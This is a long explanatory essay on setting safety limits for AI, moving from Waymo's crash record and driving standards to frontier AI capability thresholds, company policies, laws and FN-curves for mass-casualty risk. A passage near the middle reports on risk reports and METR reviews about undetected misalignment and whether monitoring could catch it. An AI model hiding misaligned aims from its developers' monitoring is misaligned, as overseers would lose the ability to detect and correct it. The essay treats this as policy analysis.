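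If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by 80%, about 570 million miles of driving would give a better than 80% chance of showing that they reduce deaths at all. That is roughly twice the distance they have driven so far. It is about a twentieth of RAND's 11 billion miles, because an 80% reduction is much easier to detect than the 20% reduction RAND assumed.

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo accepts that its results apply to the places where it operates, and none of them gets much snow. The results are therefore weak evidence about a driverless lorry on a mountain road, or about another company's cars.

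Another objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles addresses the point about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

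Waymo can't make the same comparison with sober drivers because their mileage is missing. But the gap is too wide for alcohol to explain. If we remove 30% (alcohol's share of deaths) of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers, about 41 remain, and Waymo's three would still be 93% fewer.

Critics also note that Waymo's cars often travel empty, which must lower the injury count a little. But this can't explain the equally large reduction in airbag deployments, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

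Two other features of Waymo's record matter more for AI in general. The cars can ask a person at a remote centre for advice, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and their human helpers together, and it combines many versions of the software. Waymo replies that recent versions account for most of the miles and that it tests each new version before release. Still, no single version has driven all 271 million miles, and a company that replaces its model every few months may never collect enough data on any one model to measure its rate of rare harms.

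### Which driver does the law have in mind?

Lawmakers have also mostly avoided using the average driver as the standard. The British Law Commissions put forward three possible standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The 2024 Act uses the first standard, which it words as a "careful and competent" driver. When an earlier government consulted on that standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

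Nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash. The draft principles of June 2026 set no number, although some respondents had asked for one, such as matching the safest few per cent of drivers. *Automated vehicles* explains that Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to test such a target, that local crash records are not always reliable, and that ministers must decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road before crash figures are available.

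The draft instead describes how such a driver behaves, for example by anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. An examiner can check this before anyone gets hurt. The government assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will also crash as rarely as they do. This is plausible but unproven, since a machine may make mistakes that no careful person would, so ministers must also report every year on how the vehicles perform in practice. If a company uses data about human drivers, the draft asks that the data come from comparable places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

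Germany's best-known test is easier to measure and to pass. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry concluded that the state should license automated driving only if it is expected to do less harm than human driving. The commission called this a *positive balance of risks*, and engineers usually call it a *positive risk balance*. A regulator can check it with ordinary crash statistics.

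Like GAMAB, a positive risk balance concerns total harm, so it can hide a loss to one group. Suppose that driverless cars cut deaths among car passengers from 60 to 30 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 20. The total would fall from 70 to 50, and the balance would be positive. Under the British draft, the rise in cyclist deaths would count against the cars, because the draft tells manufacturers to avoid disproportionate increases in risk to any group of road users.

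The EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour looks much more exact, but the death rate it allows per mile depends on speed. At 30 miles per hour it equals 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the American rate. At 60 miles per hour it equals 0.17, so a vehicle travelling at that speed has to be twice as safe per mile. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours on the road without a death to show that its vehicles meet the figure. At 30 miles per hour that is 900 million miles, more than three times what Waymo has driven.

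Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that the figure does not account for how well careful drivers do, although the regulation tells manufacturers to consider this where they have the data. By the regulation's reasoning, the figure may therefore be too loose. The guidance also suggests that manufacturers could tighten their criteria over time, and it lets them combine simulations with road tests so they don't have to wait for 900 million miles of driving.

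The newest rule comes from the United Nations, whose forum for vehicle standards approved a regulation on automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must do at least as well as a competent human driver. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

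This regulation does not specify how safe a competent and careful driver is either. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the company's own safety argument, audits of its safety management, and monitoring of vehicles on the road. In May, Britain proposed guidance asking each manufacturer to explain how it applied the standard. Under the proposal, as summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could either compare its system with a model of a reference driver or check the system's behaviour, so two companies could meet the same rule using quite different reference drivers.

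### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

Surveys suggest that many people would not be satisfied with self-driving vehicles that were only as safe as human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether traffic risks of various sizes were acceptable. Some respondents judged the risks of human-driven vehicles and others judged those of self-driving ones, so nobody had to say how many times safer self-driving vehicles should be. The researchers then compared the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups would accept.

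Survey respondents found self-driving vehicles as tolerable as human-driven ones only if the self-driving vehicles were four to five times as safe. The risk had to be about a hundredth of the present risk on the roads before half of the respondents found it acceptable. This second result is less reliable, because people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart.

In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people were reluctant to use self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. One reason was a general distrust of algorithms. Another was that people tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that is only safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Attempts to correct these attitudes had little success.

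Some of that confidence may be justified. When a few people do much of the harm, they raise the average, so most people are safer than average. In the Swedish records, the 96% with no violent conviction were all less violent than the average Swede. A sober, attentive driver who switched to a self-driving car as safe as the average driver would take on extra risk, even though total deaths might not change.

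In workshops for the British government, support for the "careful and competent" standard was moderate, and it grew once people understood that the standard was higher than the average. *Automated vehicles* also cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which suggested that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support.

On injuries, Waymo's cars already meet the lower of the two demands that Liu and colleagues found. An 82% reduction makes them between five and six times as safe as human drivers. For serious injuries they are about 19 times as safe, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 90. The cars are still some way short of the higher demand, a hundredth of the risk, and no one can yet test Liu and colleagues' benchmark using deaths.

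Waiting for driverless cars to become much safer than human drivers would also lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves of RAND compared hundreds of possible futures in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of them, allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The cars can only save those lives if people are willing to ride in them.

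## What kind of limit do AI developers and regulators use now?

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because human crashes are common enough to count. The companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, worry most about disasters that have never happened, such as a terrorist starting a pandemic with a chatbot's help. They mostly decide which abilities a model may have before it needs stronger safeguards, and the new laws on AI largely leave that decision to them. The companies rarely limit the probability of such a disaster.

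### Abilities, risks and computing power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gives an early and thorough account of the limits available. A *capability threshold* is an ability that triggers extra precautions, such as being able to guide a science student through making a chemical weapon. A *risk threshold* limits the probability of a stated amount of harm, as HSE's limits do. Regulators also use *compute thresholds*, which are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The amount of calculation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need closer examination.

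A company can test whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a virus, but it can't test whether the model adds a one-in-a-million risk of a pandemic. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. The company first decides how much risk to accept. It then draws up a *risk model*, a description of the steps that lead from an ability to a harm, and uses it to work out how capable the AI could become before the risk exceeded that amount. Its testers then only have to check for that level of ability.

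Suppose a company will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps somebody carry out a biological attack, and it expects ten groups a year to try (these figures are invented). The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most

1/10,000 ÷ 10 = 1 in 100,000.

Experts would still have to guess how capable a model must be to give that much help. But outsiders could see the number behind the capability threshold and dispute it.

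A risk threshold also lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit, and makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is fine. But a strict threshold gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the germ, so that no single assessor can easily steer the total. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to base decisions on alone. They also think regulators should eventually set the thresholds, because regulators have the most legitimate claim to do so.

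Koessler and colleagues want companies to state any increase in risk in absolute terms, and they compare heart attacks with shark attacks to show why. Heart disease kills nearly 700,000 Americans a year, so a 5% rise would mean about 34,000 more deaths. Sharks kill about six people a year worldwide, so a 5% rise would mean one more death about every three years.

A limit also has to account for the number of dangers it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the earlier total of 90. An AI company that sets separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would also need to add them up, or it could meet every limit and still run three times the risk it meant to accept.

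### What the companies promise

Companies have mostly adopted the capability thresholds without the risk thresholds behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. No company stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. Several said how severe a disaster they had in mind, but not what probability of it they would accept.

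Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is the most recent policy in the table below. The other rows describe the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored.

| Company | Severity | Probability | Compared with what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For new biological or chemical weapons, an event at least comparable to COVID-19 | In words, such as "significantly more likely" | A world with only the best AI models of 2023; for AI research, the fastest earlier progress |
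| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | For self-improvement, the pace of progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | None | Historical rates of progress; competitors' models |
| Meta | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | None, but it hopes to quantify risks | For one kind of cyberattack, what criminals charge for the same service |
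| xAI | For misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None | None found in its severity threshold |

Some of the comparisons are more precise than the severities. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress, and gives an example. If models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure, two years of normal progress makes them 9 × 9 = 81 times better, so doubling the rate means becoming 81 times better in one year, rather than 18 times.

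Google DeepMind used to have a similar number. An earlier version of its policy gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI substantially speeding up AI research. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version referred only to "historical rates", without the dates or the multiple. This baseline is much weaker because it will include more and more years in which AI was already doing some of the research.

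Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and the median company got 18%. Because these scores measure what companies put in writing, a company would do well with a detailed policy even if it ignored it, and badly with a short policy even if its habits were good. xAI promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. SaferAI, which did the scoring, also helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

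GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy listed the safeguards each level of capability would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with one that separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the second list on its own, because if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

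### What the laws require

California's SB 53 comes closest to a numerical limit, but it gives a number only for the size of the harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't give a probability for that. By contrast, HSE's limit for an industrial site specifies both a death toll of 50 and a frequency.

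California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a policy that explains their own thresholds. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its policy, so a company with vague thresholds runs less risk of a fine than one with precise thresholds. The law also sets a baseline by excluding the risk from information that a model gives out if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook is therefore compared with the textbook, not with another company's chatbot.

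New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor's amendments then brought the law closer to California's.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, under which they model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. Developers may give their estimates in words, and they set their own levels of acceptable risk, based mainly on what the model can do.

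The European code also has a rule similar to GAMAB, the French railway principle. A developer may skip certain checks, including outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full process. This saves work when a company releases a slightly cheaper version of an old model. The rule relies on the first assessment to establish whether the old model was safe enough.

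The laws resemble the companies' policies, which, according to GovAI, served as a foundation for all three laws. Nobody had chosen a probability when lawmakers adopted this approach, and lawmakers didn't choose one either.

### Can anyone check the judgements?

A company that gives no probability has to persuade people in some other way that its risk is low. Anthropic has promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims in words. For example, it considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected *misalignment* (aims its developers didn't intend) throughout its behaviour. If a model did, the report considers safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

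A reader who wants to compare these claims with a numerical limit needs to know what numbers the words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the problem exists and the safeguards would fail is

5% × 40% = 2%.

If the words mean 1 in 1,000 and 80%, the answer is 1 in 5,000, which is a hundred times lower. Both readings are reasonable in ordinary English.

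METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report's case on misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is worrying for any limit, because a company can't show that it is within its limit with a measurement that would come out low even if the risk were high.

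Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the conclusions stayed the same. But the public version of the report lacked some examples that had made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research, where the fear is that AI will speed up AI or weapons development faster than anyone can respond. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By November METR had seen much more private evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk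 from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Experts with the same documents could thus disagree about whether a model had passed a capability threshold, even though capability thresholds are supposed to be the easy kind to check.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but it means the public has to trust METR. By contrast, anyone can calculate Waymo's crash rate by dividing its crashes by the miles its cars have driven.

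Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review whenever a risk report leaves out important information and covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether a model has passed. If they decide it hasn't, the policy guarantees an outside review of the report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Anthropic has also invited reviews voluntarily.

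### Compared with what?

These policies use several different baselines for comparison, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the size of the limit. Suppose a new model gives a would-be attacker a 15% chance of making a biological weapon. The table compares this model with four invented alternatives.

| Baseline | Attacker's chance of success | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
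| Internet and textbooks, no AI | 1% | 14 percentage points |
| The company's previous model | 12% | 3 points |
| The best competing model | 14% | 1 point |
| Help from a human expert | 30% | −15 points |

A company with a limit of five points would have to hold the model back under the first baseline but could release it under any of the others. The human baseline, which worked quite well for driving, is nearly useless here. An expert would help the attacker more than the model does, but very few experts are willing to help terrorists. The relevant human baseline would be the expert help that attackers actually get, which is probably close to none.

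The argument for comparing a model with its competitors is that withholding it may do little to reduce risk. If an attacker has a 15% chance of success with one company's model and 14% with another's, withholding the first removes one percentage point of risk and all of the model's benefits to honest users. Similarly, it would make little sense to ban a chatbot for repeating what is in every public library. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 for judging AI by what it adds to existing threats, given existing defences, and most tests for weapons risk now do some version of this.

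A limit measured against the best competing model can let risk build up, because that model keeps changing. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of success without AI, and every company follows a rule that a new model may add at most two percentage points to the best one available. If each release adds the full two points, the chance is 21% after ten releases. A limit of five points above the risk without AI would have stopped the third release. GAMAB tightens over time because each new metro is usually safer than the last, but the same rule loosens when each new product is more dangerous.

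Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call it a slippery slope to accept a new model because earlier ones were nearly as bad. They are especially concerned about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have already copied. Each open release would permanently raise the baseline for the next one, so they reject this argument for open models.

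Competitors can also use each other's models as an excuse. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and either model alone would raise the attacker's chance from 1% to 14%. Each company can truthfully say that its own model made no difference because the other was available, even though the two together added 13 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues mention the legal test of whether the harm would have happened "but for" the model, and under that test, neither company would be responsible. They also foresaw a worse case, in which each company is reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

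Several companies have left themselves room to make this argument. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had added a clause to its policy that allows it to justify a release by arguing that it adds little risk compared with its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions help, but the last one again compares the risk with that of a world that already contains the rival's model.

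Anthropic sets itself more conditions. It says it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, the company must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. These conditions should prevent Anthropic from making the argument casually, but they don't limit how much risk it may accept once it has the required approvals.

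Anthropic has also promised to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry in certain cases where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. This would tighten its limits, whereas OpenAI's clause only allows OpenAI to loosen its own in response to a rival's bad behaviour.

Comparing each model with a world without AI keeps the accepted risk from creeping up as new models are released. Anthropic uses a baseline close to this for new biological and chemical weapons. It asks whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would have to recruit if it had only the AI models of 2023. Because that date doesn't change, the comparison works much like a fixed limit.

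But the world of 2023 gets harder to measure every year. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as criminals use AI for everything, often in ways investigators can't see. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers, forbid half of them to use AI, and compare how the two halves do on a harmless version of the task. Even this comparison will eventually become strange, because the volunteers without AI will never have had to work without it before.

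### Could AI have a fixed number?

Raman and colleagues propose that, in this sort of experiment, a model should count as an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points or more at any stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. For tests that grade attack plans instead, they would apply the same threshold to the increase in accuracy or completeness. The baseline is what people can do with the internet and, for expert attackers, perhaps specialist textbooks.

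That is an enormous number by the standards of other industries. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an attacker with only the internet has an independent 30% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%.

A model that raised each chance to 50% would add only 20 points at every stage, so it would stay under the limit. But the chance of completing the attack would rise to 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%, 13 times as high. If ten groups tried each year, an attack would succeed about every three years on average, instead of every 41.

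Raman and colleagues present their figure as a starting point, and they prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to none. They wanted an increase that was clearly more than detectable but left some margin before a severe one. They also note that Anthropic had set a warning line for the accuracy of answers at about 25 points. Applying that number to the chance that an attack succeeds is a bigger change than it seems, similar to using FDA's number for meat to set limits for toxic waste cleanup.

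A large limit is easier to test, though, because small rises take far more volunteers to detect. By the standard formula, a researcher needs about 60 volunteers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 55%, and about 33,000 for the same chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 31%. The invented company that could accept an extra 1 in 100,000 per group would never find out from an experiment whether it had met its limit. Raman and colleagues sensibly suggest requiring the top of the estimated range, not just the middle, to be under the threshold, which would make it harder for a company to pass with a small study.

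AI developers and regulators could instead borrow a number from nuclear power or aviation. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied each other's limits, which may be why so many industries use one in a million per year. Limits for large disasters vary much more. The acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. A company free to choose its precedent could therefore pick a limit 100,000 times looser than the strictest one.

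A stronger objection is that nobody can estimate AI risk finely enough to use such a number. An engineer can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and give each a probability. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on the subject, explain that this doesn't work for a general-purpose model, because people use it for almost anything and it can fail in ways that look like success. Tests of ability don't supply the missing probabilities, because they measure what a model can do but not how often somebody will use it to do harm.

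Researchers are trying to produce the missing estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe one method, which starts with records of past cyberattacks and divides each type of attack into steps. Experts estimate how much an AI with a given test score would help at each step, and a computer combines their answers into a range for the yearly damage. The researchers have also tried replacing the experts with language models. Most such calculations assume that the steps are independent. If an attack has three independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 1 in 1,000. But if the same skill decides all three, anyone who can do one can do them all, and the chance is 1 in 10. Ten uncertain quantities form 45 pairs that might be related in this way, and experts have little data on any of them.

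Estimates of this kind are very wide even without AI. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that laboratory accidents could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. At 80 million deaths per pandemic, the average would be between about 6,000 and 143,000 deaths a year. Other experts disputed the study's assumptions. No one could use an estimate like this to tell whether a laboratory met a limit of one in a million. A coarse limit might still be useful, because the estimate would be good enough to show if a laboratory were far above one in 1,000.

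Many experts still support thresholds despite this uncertainty. In a 2024 survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set them. Nearly 97% thought it technically feasible to halt the development or release of a model that crossed one.

Numbers are much easier to get for harms that happen every day. Raman and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb for discrimination, under which the rate of good outcomes for one group should be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the rate for another. An auditor can check this from a few thousand loan decisions, without relying on hypothetical scenarios about terrorist attacks. The rule compares two groups of applicants, not the AI with the loan officers it replaced, so a bank's AI could fail the test while still being fairer than its staff.

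## Do limits per person or per action still protect when AI acts at scale?

An auditor can measure how often a bank's AI treats applicants unfairly, but the number of people it harms also depends on how many loans it decides. The same is true of rare, serious harms. If an AI system does serious harm once in every billion actions and takes a trillion actions a year, the expected number of serious harms is

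1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1,000 per year.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit would protect people much less if applied to each action of an AI system that takes a trillion actions a year. The world's airliners fly very roughly 100 million hours a year, so a failure that occurs once in a billion flight-hours happens about once a decade. At one serious harm per billion actions, the AI system would do serious harm about three times a day.

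A trillion messages a year is a realistic figure for one popular product. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of the company's product leads, puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion a week in November. They would reach a trillion by sending about 16 messages each per week, and they probably send more. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often as time goes on. ChatGPT had also gained 200 million users in two months. If the harm per message and the messages per user stayed the same, that growth would have raised total harm by a fifth.

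Some companies report their volume in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Google's *Q3 earnings call* reported over 1.3 quadrillion a month in autumn 2025. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objects that this figure mostly reflects computing effort rather than real use. Tokens would be a poor unit for a risk limit for the same reason. If a new model used ten times as many tokens to reach the same answers, its harm per token would fall by 90% even though it caused just as much harm.

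### Replacing human work or adding to it

Suppose people do some task 100 billion times a year and cause one serious harm per billion, or 100 in total. If an AI with the same harm rate takes over all of this work, the total is still 100. But if the AI makes the task so cheap that people want it done a trillion times, the total rises to 1,000. The AI still meets a limit of "no worse than a human", although it has added 900 serious harms a year. Total harm stays level only if

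(AI's harm rate ÷ human rate) × (new volume ÷ old volume) = 1,

so an AI that does ten times as much work has to be ten times safer.

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. By this measure, they could replace all human driving in the places they serve, and travel there could grow more than fivefold before injuries returned to the old level.

ChatGPT both replaces existing activity and adds new activity. According to ClawBeat, it now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. OpenAI counts requests that people would once have taken to a search engine, so many of these queries replace searches, and the search engine is the natural baseline for them. ChatGPT's users also make 1.5 billion images a week, or 78 billion a year, and very few of those users would otherwise have hired an illustrator. If one image in a billion did serious harm, such as a forged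 photograph that set off a riot, there would be 78 such harms a year. Nearly all of them would be additional, even if human forgers did as much harm per image.

New activity can also prevent harm. A chatbot may give a useful warning to someone who can't afford a doctor and would otherwise get no advice. A regulator who counted only the added harms would miss this benefit, but comparing the chatbot with a doctor would also be using the wrong baseline.

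### Two ways to run a one-in-a-million risk

Suppose AI exposes each of the world's eight billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, HSE's upper limit for a broadly acceptable risk. If the risks are independent, about 8,000 people die each year. But everyone would face the same individual risk if AI instead had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everybody at once.

| | Separate accidents | One disaster that kills everyone |
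|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to each person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths per year | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | about 7,800 to 8,200 | none |
| Chance of human extinction within a century | practically zero | about 1 in 10,000 |

Governments would notice the separate accidents in the first year and could respond. The disaster would cause no deaths until it was too late to act. It would also prevent every later generation from being born, a loss that a count of expected deaths leaves out.

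HSE faced a smaller version of this problem when it advised councils on building near chemical plants. It considered a supermarket on a site where a resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year. A shopper who spends an hour a week there would face a risk of about 1 in 17 million. But the shop is full of people, so a major accident would still be a disaster. HSE therefore treated a shop with 100 customers at peak times as equivalent to ten houses.

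Lorries that carry explosives are an even clearer case, because each one passes any given house in a few seconds. Williamson (1992), in *Risks from the Transport of Explosives*, reports on a national study by a government advisory committee. The committee found that the risk to individuals along the routes was minimal, but concluded that the risk to the country as a whole needed reducing.

### Limits on large accidents

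Engineers describe the danger of large accidents with an *FN-curve*, short for frequency and number. For each number of deaths *N*, the curve gives the frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least that many people. Suppose a chemical site has a fire that kills one person every 100 years on average, an explosion that kills ten every 1,000 years, and a gas leak that kills 100 every 10,000 years. The frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths includes both the explosion and the leak:

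1/1,000 + 1/10,000 = 11 in 10,000 per year.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and require the whole curve to stay below it. The limit usually has the form

*F* = *k*/*N*^*a*

which is a straight line with slope −*a* when both scales are logarithmic. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer, so the regulator is deliberately stricter about large accidents than their average death toll would justify.

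HSE's societal criterion is a single point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year, which HSE guidance for chemical sites extended into a line with a slope of −1. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found a rough consensus elsewhere in Europe on a slope of −2, starting from 1 in 1,000 per year for a single death.

| Deaths | Highest frequency per year, British point with slope −1 | Highest frequency per year, slope −2 |
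|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

If we extend the British line to eight billion deaths, it allows a frequency of 1 in 800 billion per year. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing everybody would be 800,000 times too high. The extrapolation isn't reliable, since HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. But the gap shows that a limit on individual risk can allow a far higher chance of mass death than the British line would.

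### The island behind the British criterion

The British point comes from Canvey Island, a populated island in the Thames estuary with large oil and gas installations. In 1973 a company got permission to build another refinery there, and a public inquiry later considered whether to revoke that permission. Two ministers then asked for a study of the dangers from all the island's existing and planned installations, which the Atomic Energy Authority's safety specialists carried out (Hansard, 1978).

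*Risques inhérents aux différentes sources d'énergie*, an article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin, gives the estimated individual risk from the existing installations as 530 in a million per year at the start and 130 in a million after improvements. Even the lower figure is a little above the limit of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million) that HSE later set for the public.

Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the island, once improved, was just tolerable. The advisory committee on dangerous substances then used Canvey as the standard for judging risks from ports, roads and railways. Based on a second assessment, it put the island's risk at 500 deaths with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. In 2001 HSE cited the same island and frequency but reduced the number of deaths to 50. On a line with slope −1, that change makes the criterion ten times stricter.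 HSE did not explain the change when it stated the criterion.

The criterion is therefore another fixed number based on an existing risk. It came from a judgement about installations that mostly existed already, and HSE points out that refusing a new development costs much less than altering an old one. A regulator might reasonably be stricter with an unreleased AI model.

HSE also enforced the criterion less firmly than the word "intolerable" suggests. In the 2000s, it estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion. According to HSE guidance, since withdrawn, its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. Companies were to take cheap precautions voluntarily and make bigger changes when they replaced old plant.

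### What is wrong with the lines

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that limits set by FN-lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. A site fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however safe it is otherwise. Suppose the limit is a loose line, *F* = 1/*N*, where *F* is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. A site whose only possible accident kills 100 people once every 90 years narrowly fails, with an average of 1.1 deaths a year. A site whose curve runs exactly along the line from one death to 1,000 passes, although it averages about 7.5 deaths a year.

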